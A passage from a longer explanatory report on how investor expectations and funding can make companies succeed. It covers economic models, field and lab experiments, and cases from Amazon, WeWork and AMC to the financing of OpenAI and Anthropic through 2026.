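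Buying does not work the same way, because an uninformed speculator who bought shares and misled the managers into a bad project would own part of a company that had just wasted its money. In this model, a trader can therefore profit by making a company miss an opportunity, but not by pushing it to expand.

Goldstein and Guembel contrast their result with a 2004 model by Khanna and Sonti, in which a series of share purchases can raise a company's value if its circumstances are good. Someone who already owns shares may buy more despite private bad news, because the purchase raises the value of the shares she has. An early backer of a start-up may have a similar reason to join its next funding round.

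In Goldstein and Guembel's model, the company pays for the project out of its own earnings, and the share price matters only as information. They note that manipulation could also be profitable if a low price restricted the company's access to capital. That case is closer to funding feedback, because selling the shares would help deprive the company of money.

Feedback can also protect an overvalued company from traders who have accurate bad news. Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang show in *Feedback Effects, Asymmetric Trading, and the Limits to Arbitrage* that when a falling price persuades managers to cancel a bad project, the company becomes more valuable and short sellers earn less. Knowing this, they may not sell at all, so bad news reaches the price more slowly than good news. Selling is therefore more attractive when it may stop a good project than a bad one.

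### Ten investors and one project

Even without a stock market, investors' expectations of one another can determine whether a project gets enough money. Suppose ten investors have $1 billion each, and a project succeeds only if it raises at least $6 billion. Each $1 billion invested returns $1.5 billion if the project succeeds and $0.4 billion if it fails. The investors decide at the same time and care only about their average return. Any money they don't invest earns no interest.

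If the probability of success is p, an investor who joins can expect 1.5p + 0.4(1 − p) billion dollars. This is more than the $1 billion she started with if p is above 0.6/1.1, or about 55%.

She should invest if all the others do, because success is then certain, and stay out if none of them do, because her $1 billion cannot save the project. "All invest" and "none invest" are both stable, since no investor could do better by changing her decision alone. No outcome in between is stable, because if five to nine people have invested, anyone left out would gain by joining, and if one to four have, each of them would have done better to stay out.

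In practice, an investor has to guess what the others will do. The table assumes that each of the other nine decides independently and has the same chance of joining.

| Chance that each other investor joins | Chance of success if she joins | Expected value of her $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 27% | $0.69 billion |
| 45% | 38% | $0.82 billion |
| 50% | 50% | $0.95 billion |
| 55% | 62% | $1.08 billion |
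| 60% | 73% | $1.21 billion |

If all ten investors put this chance at 45%, they all stay out, and if they put it at 55%, they all join, even though the project is the same. A famous investor's early commitment, or a high share price, could therefore matter a great deal if it made each investor slightly more confident that the others would join.

But expectations decide the outcome only if the project is worth funding when others fund it too. If the fully funded project had only a 50% chance of working, each investor would expect to get back $0.95 billion even if all ten joined, so "all invest" would no longer be stable.

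A single investor with $6 billion could avoid this problem by paying for the whole project. Alternatively, the ten investors could agree that nobody pays unless at least six join, which would remove the risk of investing in a project that raises too little. Such an agreement is much harder to write if the company will need more money in later years and nobody knows how much.

### Why investors fear that the next round will fail

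Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2017), in *Financing Risk and Innovation*, studied companies that need to raise money repeatedly. They define financing risk as the risk that later investors will refuse to fund a project's next stage even though its prospects, if fully funded, have not changed.

A company could avoid this risk by raising all the money at the start, but investors prefer to pay in stages because they may learn that the project will not work. Suppose a company needs $100 million now and another $100 million next year, with a 40% chance of failing in between. Paying in stages saves investors the second $100 million if the company fails, or $40 million on average. If they paid everything at once, the founders might want to carry on and keep spending after the bad news.

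In Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's model, a company needs the same amount of money in each period. It may then fail, find a buyer or need another round. Investors see a public signal, such as a change in an industry's expected growth, which they use to predict whether others will invest next time. Everyone is rational, and there is always enough money in the economy for every worthwhile project.

The price a buyer will pay depends on whether the company could survive without the sale. A company about to run out of cash cannot wait for a better offer, and the buyer does not have to worry about competing with it later. So fear that funding will disappear lowers the company's value today.

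The values that Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf use in their charts show how much this can matter. If the amounts are read as millions of dollars, a round costs $100 million and leads to failure 20% of the time, a sale 50% of the time and another round 30% of the time. A buyer pays $300 million if investors are still funding companies like this one and $100 million if they are not. A good or bad signal has an 80% chance of lasting into the next period, and investors require a 10% return. Their formulas give the following results.

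| What investors expect | Project's value after paying for this round |
|---|---|
| The company can always raise money, and a buyer always pays $300 million | $50 million |
| The signal is good, but funding will stop if it turns bad | $23 million |
| The signal is bad, and funding will resume only if it improves | −$35 million |

In the last row, investing would lose money on average, so nobody invests, and those who expected others to refuse turn out to be right. Yet the company has the same technology, costs and chance of failure as in the first row. In an earlier version of the paper, *Financing Risk and Bubbles of Innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2011) compared this to a bank run. Like Merton's depositors, the investors would be better off if they all stayed in.

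Investors will fund a very good project whatever the signal and will never fund a very bad one, but they fund projects in between only if they expect other investors to follow. More projects fall into this middle group when each round costs more. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf consider this consistent with biotechnology investors worrying more about financing risk than consumer internet investors do.

The fear that a company won't raise its next round can be self-fulfilling only if it reduces what the company is worth now. Suppose it doesn't, and $1 buys a 50% chance of winning $4, with another $1 buying the same chance if the first attempt fails. An investor who thinks nobody will fund the second attempt should still fund the first, because it returns $2 on average. By the same reasoning, somebody will fund the second, so the fear was mistaken. The fear could reduce the company's value by leading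 a buyer to offer less, employees to leave, or customers to delay their purchases. Subrahmanyam and Titman studied the reactions of employees and customers.

A somewhat richer investor cannot solve this problem, although she could in the ten-investor game. Even if she has enough money for two rounds, she will refuse to fund the second when the signal is bad, for the same reason as everyone else, and buyers know this. To remove the risk without making a promise, she would need enough money to fund the company indefinitely from her returns. If the company needs $5 million a year and she earns 10%, she would need $50 million.

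A binding promise to pay for further rounds would help, because a buyer would know the company could survive. But it is difficult to write a contract that releases investors if the project fails and still holds them to their promise if market conditions worsen. Without such a contract, promising one more round adds a cost equal to the round's price multiplied by the chance of failure, discounted by one year. For a $100 million round and a 10% discount rate, this is about $5 million if the chance of failure is 5% and $36 million if it is 40%.

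The most novel ventures therefore suffer most. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf compare a coal power station with a refinery for a new biofuel. Builders already understand coal technology, so investors can commit the full cost at the start. The refinery must first go through pilot tests and a demonstration plant, and investors want to be able to stop funding it after each stage. Its developers have to raise money several times, and investors may have lost interest by any of those rounds.

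Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf conclude that very novel technologies may need a "hot" market, in which investors expect money to remain available. If so, many companies funded during a boom may fail because investors backed more experimental projects, not because the investors were careless. Following the crowd can also be sensible, since a venture worth funding alongside other investors may be a bad investment without them. When money becomes scarce, fewer companies will probably raise any, but those that do may raise enough for several years.

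The model explains how investors respond to the signal but not what changes it. Angeletos, Lorenzoni and Pavan (2021) offer one possible answer. Entrepreneurs and venture capitalists care about what stock-market investors believe, because those beliefs affect how much a company can raise in an IPO. Stock-market investors, in turn, may take a rise in the number of start-ups as evidence that the industry will be profitable. Each group can mistake the other's optimism for independent information, which produces larger surges in start-ups, IPOs and share prices than fundamentals justify.

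### What a self-sustaining feedback needs

Feedback can raise a company's valuation without making it rise forever. The company that would be worth $40 billion without the effect of its valuation settled at $80 billion when each extra dollar of valuation added 50 cents of worth. If each dollar added 90 cents, the valuation would settle at $400 billion. If each added a dollar or more, the valuation would keep rising until extra money became less useful.

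The benefit may also arrive all at once, as in the ten-investor game. Suppose the company would be worth $40 billion without a new data centre and $150 billion with one, and could pay for it only if investors valued the company at $100 billion or more. A valuation of either $40 billion or $150 billion would then prove correct. The economist Ricardo Caballero has since explored a similar possibility for AI investment.

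Four conditions make it more likely that funding feedback will sustain itself:

- **The company needs outside money.** If it can pay for its plans out of profits, losing investors' confidence may hurt its share price but need not stop its work. A young company with large costs and little revenue has no such protection.
- **Returns rise with scale.** Extra money must achieve more as the total grows, at least up to some point. If each additional billion achieves less than the last, the effect soon fades. It also fades if rivals raise just as much and use it to compete away the profits.
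- **Investors expect one another to keep investing.** They do not have to agree about what the company is worth. Someone who privately doubts it may still invest if she expects others to fund the next round or buy her shares.
- **Disappointing results take time to arrive.** The company must be able to raise and use the money before investors lose patience. A data centre that takes three years to build allows more time than an app that customers can reject within a week, although investors may also spend those three years paying for a mistake.

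## 2000 to 2022: experiments, studies and companies that tested whether money makes winners

Money could make a company win under the conditions above. Showing that it has done so is harder, because investors try to pick companies that would have won anyway.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 start-ups are strong and have a 50% chance of succeeding, while the other 800 have a 5% chance. Investors can partly tell them apart, so they fund 150 strong companies and 100 weak ones. Even if the money makes no difference, 32% of the funded companies will succeed, against 8% of the rest. Anyone who simply compared the two groups would conclude that funding quadruples a company's chances.

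Researchers can avoid this problem by giving out money at random, because the companies that receive it will then be no better on average than those that don't. So far, they have done this only with small sums. For larger sums, they have to look for events that changed a company's access to money for reasons unrelated to its quality, or study the histories of individual companies. The evidence below gets weaker as the sums get larger.

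### Random gifts on Kickstarter

*Field experiments of success-breeds-success dynamics* (van de Rijt, Kang and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding website where people pledge money to projects such as a film or a new gadget. The researchers took 200 new projects that had no backers and gave money to a random half of them. Of the projects that received a gift, 70% later attracted at least one more donor, compared with 39% of those that received nothing. The average number of later donations was 2.49 with the gift and 1.11 without it.

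Projects received the gift at random, so their quality cannot explain a gap this large. But larger gifts did not clearly work better. In a further test on projects with goals of up to $5,000, the researchers gave some projects nothing, some 1% of their goal from one donor, and some 4% from four donors. Of these groups, 32%, 74% and 87% respectively went on to attract other money, and the difference between one donor and four could easily have been chance. Most of the benefit seems to come from getting a first backer.

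Fear of losing money probably played little part, because Kickstarter collects pledges only if a project reaches its goal. The agreement in the earlier example would have protected the ten investors in much the same way. Early gifts more likely drew attention to a project or led people to think it was good. Investors in a company usually have no such protection, so they may have more reason to care what others do.

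The researchers also tried Epinions, a product review website, where they gave "very helpful" ratings to a random selection of 305 new reviews that they considered equally deserving. Two weeks later, those reviews had an average of 14.9 further positive ratings, compared with 11.4 for the rest. On Change.org, they added 12 signatures to a random half of 200 petitions. These petitions then attracted an average of 2.32 more signatures, compared with 1.74 for the others, a difference too small to rule out chance.

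In *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior* (2016), van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues posted 400 similar petitions about economic inequality, each starting with 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures. Among people who signed only one of the petitions, the average number of later signatures rose from 0.47 with the smallest start to 0.81 with the largest. The effect was real but tiny, since it took about 150 initial signatures to gain one more. None of the petitions reached the website's list of popular petitions, so the experiment measured only the influence of seeing that strangers had signed. It did not measure the effect of other advantages, such as the news coverage and bigger sales team that a company gets when it raises a record sum.

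The sociologist Healy (2014), in *success breeds success up to a point*, was struck by how much luck mattered on websites designed to let a crowd reward quality. Still, van de Rijt and colleagues doubted that this kind of feedback could produce extreme inequality without differences in quality or some other advantage. Their Kickstarter experiment measured only whether money attracted more money, not whether the projects made better products with it.

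### Bubbles in markets where everyone can work out the right price

In a laboratory, researchers can fix what a share is worth and see whether people's expectations move its price away from that value. Hommes, Sonnemans and colleagues (2008), in *Expectations and Bubbles in Asset Pricing Experiments*, asked groups of six people to forecast the price of an imaginary share, which a computer traded for them. The participants knew that the share paid an average dividend of 3 per period and that a safe investment earned 5%, so they could calculate that the share was worth 3/0.05, or 60.

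The experimenters paid people for accurate forecasts, but the forecasts also determined the price. The computer essentially averaged the forecasts of the next period's price, added the dividend of 3 and divided by 1.05. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60. If everyone forecasts 80, the price is about 79, so they all earn nearly the full reward for a forecast that is 20 too high.

Trends strengthen themselves in the same way. Suppose the price has just gone from 60 to 65. Participants forecast two periods ahead of the last price they have seen, so those who expect it to keep rising by 5 a period choose 75. The computer then sets the new price at about 74, so a rise of 5 is followed by a rise of 9. Very large bubbles formed in five of the six groups, although participants could not talk to one another or see each other's forecasts. Later experiments found large bubbles in groups of up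 to 100 people.

In other experiments, a higher expected price led to a lower actual one, as when farmers expect a high wheat price and plant more. Forecasts in those experiments settled on the correct value, which suggests that poor arithmetic was not the main cause of the bubbles. Positive feedback makes it profitable to share other people's mistakes. *Reflexivity, expectations feedback and almost self-fulfilling equilibria* (Hommes, 2013) connects these results with Soros's theory. But the results support only half of funding feedback, because no company could sell the imaginary shares and spend the money, so a share was worth 60 however high its price went.

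*Machine Spirits* (2026) repeats this market with AI language models, again with six traders, 50 periods and a correct price of 60. The models are given the dividend and the interest rate but not the equation that sets the price. Because they could calculate the share's value, a bubble should be quite hard to produce.

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether AI traders behave like people. In *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025), agents running on the older model GPT-3.5 produced large price swings under positive feedback, and the outcome depended strongly on how much of the past the agents could remember. By contrast, *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that AI traders typically kept prices near fundamental value in a kind of market where people tend to create bubbles.

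*Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) built markets from 14 language models, usually with 20 copies of one model trading a share worth 14. The models expected recent price movements to continue. During bubbles, their written reasoning described chasing momentum and riding the bubble, as Abreu and Brunnermeier had expected informed human traders to do. Instructions made the bubbles smaller when they discouraged these habits and larger when they encouraged them. A bubble among AI traders may therefore be better evidence about the model and its instructions than about investors.

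### Venture capitalists who were lucky early

Venture capital (VC) firms buy stakes in start-ups, and firms that do well early tend to keep doing well. Nanda, Samila and Sorenson (2020) argue in *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success* that much of this persistence comes not from skill but from a reputation the firms first gained by luck. Nanda is also one of the two economists who developed the theory of financing risk.

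One study examined American venture capital investments made between 1961 and 2008, 46,013 of them according to IESE Business School (2019). About 20% of the investments led to an IPO. For each additional IPO among a VC firm's first ten companies, the IPO rate among all its later investments was 1.6 percentage points higher, a relative increase of about 8%. Roughly half of this advantage came from where, when and at what stage the firm invested.

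To separate luck from skill, Nanda and colleagues looked at how other VC firms had done in the same places at the same times. If a firm first invested in Californian chip makers, and its rivals' Californian chip makers also did well that year, the firm had probably benefited from a good market rather than a special talent for choosing companies. Early success that the researchers could predict from rivals' results was as strongly linked to later success as early success in general.

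When the successful firms moved into industries or regions that were new to them, they chose no better than other firms, which suggests that they were not especially good at spotting promising industries. After an early success, they invested as part of larger groups and moved towards later funding rounds, when it is easier to tell which start-ups will succeed. Once the researchers allowed for these changes, most of the remaining advantage disappeared.

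Nanda and colleagues conclude that founders and other investors mistake early luck for ability and offer the lucky firm better deals, which make it look able. A good early market could also have left a firm with more money, contacts and experience, which would help even if nobody misjudged it. Either way, the advantage fades, though it was still visible for as many as 50 later investments.

The finding also weakens a common argument for funding feedback. If famous investors get to choose among the best start-ups, their companies will win more often even if their money is no more useful than anyone else's. Their money can also cost founders more. Nanda and colleagues cite earlier research in which founders accepted lower valuations from prestigious VC firms, giving up more of their companies to get a well-known backer.

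### Start-ups that expect money to run short

A start-up with plenty of cash may still become cautious if it doubts that it can raise more. *Financing Risk and Entrepreneurial Activity* (Chen, 2025) measures this doubt using news articles. Chen used a GPT language model to classify a sample of *Wall Street Journal* articles by whether each implied that a company would have trouble raising money. Chen then trained smaller models on these classifications and used them to rate 4.1 million articles about roughly half of 148,880 American start-ups.

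The resulting measure fell sharply when a start-up raised money but returned to its earlier level within two quarters. Companies that scored higher were less likely to raise another round, and raised less when they did.

Weak companies attract worried articles, so just comparing start-ups with high and low scores would be misleading. Chen used sudden changes in economic uncertainty, such as swings in oil prices and exchange rates, around the dates the articles appeared. Such shocks can make future funding look less certain without any change in the company. He focused on start-ups that had raised money within the past six quarters and were unlikely to be short of cash already.

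When the estimated probability of future funding trouble rose by 10 percentage points, these start-ups produced about 8% fewer patents and their employment grew about 20% more slowly. Their chance of failure rose by about 0.55 percentage points. The drop in patents was largest for the most original inventions, which fits the theory that financing risk is worst for novel projects. Larger, later-stage start-ups also reacted more strongly, perhaps because they depend more on investors' opinions.

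These effects may be overstated. In figures from a conference poster, Chen's *Financing Risk and Startup Growth* also reports a plain comparison, in which 10 points of extra financing risk go with only 0.4% fewer patents. The estimate based on economic uncertainty is 20 times as large. The plain comparison may understate the effect because news articles are a poor guide to what founders believe. But an uncertain economy can also hurt start-ups in other ways, such as by making customers postpone purchases, which could inflate the larger estimate. Chen checked that the shocks were unrelated to what the start-ups had done beforehand, but this doesn't show that the shocks affected them only through funding.

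### Listed companies that need to sell shares

Morck and colleagues found that share prices explained little of companies' investment, and saw little sign that investment by small companies was more sensitive to share prices. In *When Does the Market Matter?* (2003), Baker, Stein and Wurgler thought that size was a poor measure of whether a company needed to sell shares. They instead ranked companies by cash flow, cash holdings, dividends and debt, reasoning that a company with little cash and heavy debts has few ways to pay for new projects other than selling shares.

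Their data contained 52,101 yearly observations of American companies from 1980 to 1999. They compared each company's capital spending with its Q, roughly its market value divided by the accounting value of its assets. The table shows what their results imply for a company with $1 billion of assets when its Q rises by 0.93, a typical variation in the sample.

| | Least dependent on selling shares | Most dependent on selling shares |
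|---|---|---|
| Increase in spending per unit of Q, as a share of assets | 1.2% | 3.3% |
| Extra yearly spending when Q rises by 0.93 | about $11 million | about $31 million |

The median company in the sample would spend about $60 million a year, so $31 million is a large change. Most economists believed that cash flow mattered more than the share price, but the reverse was true among the most dependent companies.

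But better opportunities can raise both a company's share price and its investment. Baker and colleagues therefore looked at share returns over the next three years. If a company had sold overpriced shares to pay for its investment, its later returns should have been poor. They found that high investment did tend to precede poor returns, and more so for companies that depended on selling shares. This is harder to explain by good opportunities alone, though later returns are only a rough sign of earlier mispricing.

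In their model, companies with overpriced shares invest the right amount, while those that need money but have underpriced shares pass up good projects. Investors could therefore influence a race between two equally able companies by undervaluing one that cannot fund its own projects, even if they overvalue neither.

### Amazon's bond sale, February 2000

Amazon raised a large sum just before investors stopped supplying money. In February 2000, it sold €690 million of bonds (slightly less in dollars at the time), mainly to European investors. The bonds paid 6.875% interest and could be exchanged for Amazon shares, which was attractive while the shares were popular. The Nasdaq index of mostly technology companies peaked in March and then collapsed.

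Amazon lost $1.4 billion in 2000, and by the autumn of 2001 its shares had fallen more than 90% from their high. In mid-2001, the company had about $600 million in cash and securities, less than the bond sale had raised. Its share price had to be high only in the month when it needed to borrow. Without the bond sale, Amazon would probably have had to accept a rescue on harsh terms or make much deeper cuts.

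The money gave Amazon time, but the company still had to fix its business. It cut 1,300 jobs in January 2001 and made its first quarterly profit, $5 million, at the end of that year. Webvan, an online grocer, had also raised money before the crash, including $375 million in its November 1999 IPO. It built expensive automated warehouses, did not get enough orders to pay for them, and went bankrupt in July 2001. Webvan's failure shows that early money was not enough to save it, but two companies cannot show how often early money does save a business.

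### SoftBank and WeWork, 2017 to 2023

WeWork rented office space on long leases, divided it up and rented it out on short contracts. In 2017, the Japanese investor SoftBank and its Vision Fund agreed to put $4.4 billion into the company and its Asian businesses. In January 2019, another SoftBank investment valued WeWork at $47 billion.

The money helped WeWork grow to 528 locations in 111 cities by June 2019, and many property owners were willing to sign long leases with it. But the IPO prospectus it published that August showed a loss of $1.9 billion in 2018 on revenue of $1.8 billion, and about $47 billion in future lease payments. Stock-market investors refused to pay anything near SoftBank's price, so WeWork withdrew the IPO in September. In October, SoftBank arranged a $9.5 billion rescue that valued the company at about $8 billion.

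With SoftBank's money, WeWork could open offices but could not make tenants pay more than the offices cost to run. It had to take on more rent to gain more tenants, so growth did not lower its unit costs as it might have for a software company. The $47 billion valuation was poor evidence that investors in general believed in the company, because it came largely from SoftBank, which had the most to lose if the price fell.

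WeWork went public in 2021 by merging with a listed company, and filed for bankruptcy in November 2023. The pandemic had emptied offices, so the bankruptcy alone does not prove that the business could never have worked. The failed IPO is better evidence because it came before the pandemic.

### AMC's share sales in 2021

The pandemic closed the cinema chain AMC's theatres, and by early 2021 the company was close to running out of money. Small investors, many of whom encouraged one another on Reddit, then bought its shares, partly to inflict losses on professionals who had sold them short. These investors could push up the price without believing that AMC would succeed. AMC sold new shares as the price rose.

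| Sale in 2021 | New shares | Money raised | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 63.3 million | $305 million | about $4.80 |
| May | 43 million | $428 million | about $10 |
| 1 June | 8.5 million | $230.5 million | about $27 |
| 3 June | 11.6 million | $587 million | about $51 |

These sales raised about $1.55 billion. To raise the last $587 million at the January price, AMC would have had to issue about 122 million shares, more than ten times as many as it did. People bought the shares even though AMC warned them in its prospectus of 3 June not to buy unless they were prepared to lose all or a substantial part of their money.

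The sales probably kept AMC out of bankruptcy. Cineworld, which owned the rival American chain Regal, also had empty cinemas but no similar wave of small investors, and it filed for bankruptcy in September 2022. Differences in the two companies' debts may also have mattered.

AMC could not use the money to bring people back to the cinema or clear its debts of more than $5 billion, and it lost almost another $1 billion in 2022. It also could not keep taking advantage of its high share price, because it had already issued almost all the shares it was legally allowed to. In July 2021 it dropped a request to issue 25 million more because too many shareholders objected. AMC's enthusiastic new owners had financed its survival, but many had paid far too much for their shares, which by the end of 2022 had fallen about 90% from their peak.

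### Can investors pay to remove a company's rivals?

A company can win without a better product if it can keep selling at a loss until its rivals close. The law professors Matthew Wansley and Samuel Weinstein argued in *Venture Predation* (2023) that venture capital makes this strategy more attractive than American courts have assumed.

In ordinary predatory pricing, a company sells below cost, drives out its competitors and then raises prices to recover its losses. The US Supreme Court has doubted that this happens often, because the company takes sure losses now for uncertain profits later, and higher prices may attract new competitors. In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993), the court therefore required anyone alleging predatory pricing to show that the company was likely to recover its losses.

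Wansley and Weinstein replied that even if a start-up never recovers any of its losses, its early investors can profit by selling their shares to others who expect it to become a monopoly. Suppose a VC firm pays $20 million for 20% of a delivery company. The company raises more money from others and loses $300 million on cheap deliveries, which drives out two smaller rivals. New investors expect it to dominate the market and value it at $2 billion. Even if later funding rounds have cut the VC firm's stake to 10%, it can sell that stake for $200 million. If the company then fails to raise its prices, the new investors bear the loss.

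Wansley and Weinstein's main example is Uber, which used billions of dollars from investors to subsidise rides. A smaller rival, Sidecar, stopped offering rides at the end of 2015 and later sued Uber, claiming that Uber had set fares below cost to drive out competitors. If the claim is right, funding strengthened Uber by weakening its rivals, an effect that none of the studies above would have detected.

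Cheap rides can also have an innocent purpose. A ride service becomes more useful as more people join, because passengers wait less and drivers spend less time without a fare. Low initial prices may therefore improve the service by attracting more people, and passengers benefit from them while they last. Sidecar might also have failed against Uber at any price, so it is hard to separate a company's merits from the effect of its money.

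The strategy also works badly against a rival with equally generous investors. Lyft raised billions of dollars and survived. In China, Uber was losing more than $1 billion a year competing with Didi, a well-funded local company, and in 2016 it sold Didi its Chinese business for a minority stake. Money seems most likely to remove rivals when investors have already decided to fund only one company.

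Falling prices and a failed competitor are consistent with both accounts. A better test would be whether fares later rose more in cities where Uber's rivals closed than in similar cities where they survived.

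## 2023 to September 2026: how money reached the leading AI developers

OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, and Anthropic have raised far more money than any start-ups before them. Their deals show each step of funding feedback. A high valuation lets a developer raise money cheaply and buy computing power, which it uses to build better models. Those models bring in more revenue, which raises the valuation further.

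### Ten deals in three and a half years

The table lists ten occasions on which investors valued one of the two companies. Many of the revenue figures are run rates, usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. According to Augment Pulse, a market commentary, run rate is not a standard accounting measure, and companies define it differently. Grogan (2026) lists Anthropic's valuations up to February 2026 in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, a preprint very critical of the industry. The size of OpenAI's 2026 funding round comes from Your AI Reference (2026), an anonymous website.

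| Date | Developer | Money raised | Valuation afterwards | Revenue around that time | Basis of the revenue figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | OpenAI | about $10 billion, from Microsoft | about $29 billion | $200 million forecast for 2023 | unnamed sources |
| September 2023 | Anthropic | up to $4 billion, from Amazon | about $15 billion | $41 million in 2023 | audited |
| October 2024 | OpenAI | $6.6 billion | $157 billion | run rate of about $3.6 billion | unnamed sources |
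| March 2025 | Anthropic | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | run rate of about $1 billion in January | company |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | up to $40 billion | $300 billion | run rate of $10 billion in June | company |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | $13 billion | $183 billion | run rate above $5 billion | company |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | nothing (staff sold $6.6 billion of shares) | $500 billion | run rate of about $13 billion | unnamed sources |
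| February 2026 | Anthropic | $30 billion | $380 billion | run rate of $14 billion | company |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion | $852 billion | $5.7 billion in the first quarter, or about $23 billion a year | unnamed sources |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $65 billion | $965 billion | run rate above $47 billion | company |

Anthropic's claims can be checked against its later prospectus, which gives revenue of $386 million for 2024, $4.6 billion for 2025 and $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. US rules require an audit of the yearly figures but not of the half-yearly one. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that first-quarter revenue was $4.8 billion, which leaves about $11.5 billion for the second quarter. Annualized, that is $46 billion, so the run rate Anthropic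 announced in May was about right.

Comparisons with OpenAI are less reliable. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* argues that Anthropic's accounting makes its revenue look larger than it would at companies using a different method. If a customer buys $100 of AI services through a cloud company that keeps $20, the developer reports $100 in revenue under one method and $80 under the other.

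Few other start-ups have attracted money on this scale. Crunchbase, which tracks start-up funding, counted about $300 billion of venture investment worldwide in the first quarter of 2026. About 80% went to AI companies, and about 65% went to four companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the driverless taxi company Waymo. OpenAI and Anthropic raised $152 billion, roughly half the total. The quarter included a record funding round, so it exaggerates how concentrated investment is. Not all the money arrived at once, because Amazon attached conditions to $35 billion of the $50 billion it promised OpenAI. "Venture" is also a loose description, since much of the money came from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank rather than from venture capital firms.

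### From valuation to computing power to revenue

A higher valuation made money cheaper for Anthropic. It sold about 6% to 8% of the company in each of its four rounds from March 2025 to May 2026, but the amount it raised grew from $3.5 billion to $65 billion. Raising $65 billion at the March 2025 valuation would have required selling more than half the company. OpenAI sold larger shares, about 13% in March 2025 and 14% a year later, because it raised more relative to its valuation.

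Much of the money pays for computing power. Anthropic has agreed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years and up to $45 billion with SpaceX by May 2029, according to the investment firm InterCapital. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports that the SpaceX deal gives Anthropic the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre with over 200,000 AI chips, for about $1.25 billion a month. SpaceX owns xAI, which develops the rival Grok models, so Anthropic is paying a competitor for a data centre instead of waiting years to build one. Either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice, according to Your AI Reference, so it is less secure than its length suggests.

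It is harder to tell how much the extra computing power improves the models. Grogan estimates that training cost about $43,000 for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and about $500 million for GPT-4.5 in early 2025, and argues that each increase in spending brought a smaller improvement. GPT-5, released later in 2025, used less computing power than GPT-4.5 in the first stage of training but outperformed it because OpenAI had improved the later stages. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model about as good at reasoning as OpenAI's o1. Its reported training cost was below $6 million, but that figure excluded earlier research and the purchase of the chips.

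Matsuoka expects the cost of a leading training run to rise from about $1.5 billion in 2026 to between $18 billion and $38 billion by 2030, while matching the previous generation of models becomes much cheaper. If he is right, any lead a developer buys will be temporary, and it will have to keep raising money to stay ahead.

Developers also need computing power to run their models for customers. A developer short of chips has to slow its service or turn away paying users, however good its model is. In its May 2026 announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it would use some of the new money to expand computing power to meet growing demand. This part of the feedback doesn't depend on whether a larger training run produces a much better model.

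Customers seem to value what they buy. PitchBook (2026), which analyses private companies, reported that businesses provided 80% of Anthropic's revenue, and conservatively estimated that existing customers were increasing their spending by 40% a year. More than half of the Fortune 500 each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). A high valuation might persuade a business to try a supplier, but probably not to keep spending more on a poor product.

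The developers have also promised to spend money they have not yet earned. Outlook Business' *Claude Maker Anthropic Files For IPO, Reveals $417 Bn Commitments* puts Anthropic's minimum future payments at about $417 billion, mostly for computing. Much of Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use its models each month, not on long contracts, so it could fall quickly if demand weakened, and the company would still owe these payments.

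### Suppliers that invest in their customers

In circular financing, a supplier invests in or lends to a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, examined the practice in its *Annual Economic Report 2026* (June 2026). According to the BIS, chip makers and large cloud companies buy stakes in AI developers or smaller cloud companies, which commit to buying chips or computing power for several years. Together with leases on data centres that other firms build, these deals account for a sizeable share of the industry's financing and expected revenue.

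*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026), which draws on over 13,000 public documents about connections between AI organisations, describes investment loops that include more than two companies, such as when company A invests in B, B invests in C, and C invests in A. According to the paper, some loops may be signs of a healthy industry and others may be attempts to inflate valuations. It also cites a concern that a few dominant firms are becoming "kingmakers" through their deals.

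The first large deals were between developers and cloud companies. Microsoft committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, which rented Microsoft's computers. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft's stake was about 27%, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic in 2023 and 2024 and became its main cloud supplier. Google also invests in Anthropic and supplies it, according to Khaama Press' *Anthropic IPO*. In November 2025, Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft, running on Nvidia chips.

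Nvidia had announced a much bigger plan with OpenAI that September. In a non-binding letter of intent, Nvidia proposed to invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The companies never signed the full contract. In February 2026 Nvidia agreed to put $30 billion into OpenAI's funding round instead, and in March its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the $100 billion investment would probably not happen.

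In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to install 6 gigawatts of chips from AMD, a smaller chip maker, over several years. In return, AMD gave OpenAI the right, in the form of warrants, to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about 10% of the company, for one cent each. OpenAI earns this right in stages as it installs the chips and as AMD's share price reaches a series of targets, the last of which is $600. At that price, the shares would be worth $96 billion, which OpenAI could use to help pay for the chips.

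### Following one dollar

Suppose a cloud company invests $1 in a developer, which spends it on computing power that costs the cloud company 40 cents to provide. New investors then value the developer's shares at twice the earlier price.

| Step | What the cloud company records | What the developer records |
|---|---|---|
| It buys $1 of new shares in the developer | $1 less cash and shares worth $1 | $1 more cash and a new part-owner |
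| The developer rents $1 of computing power | $1 of revenue and 60 cents of profit | $1 less cash and a cost of $1 |
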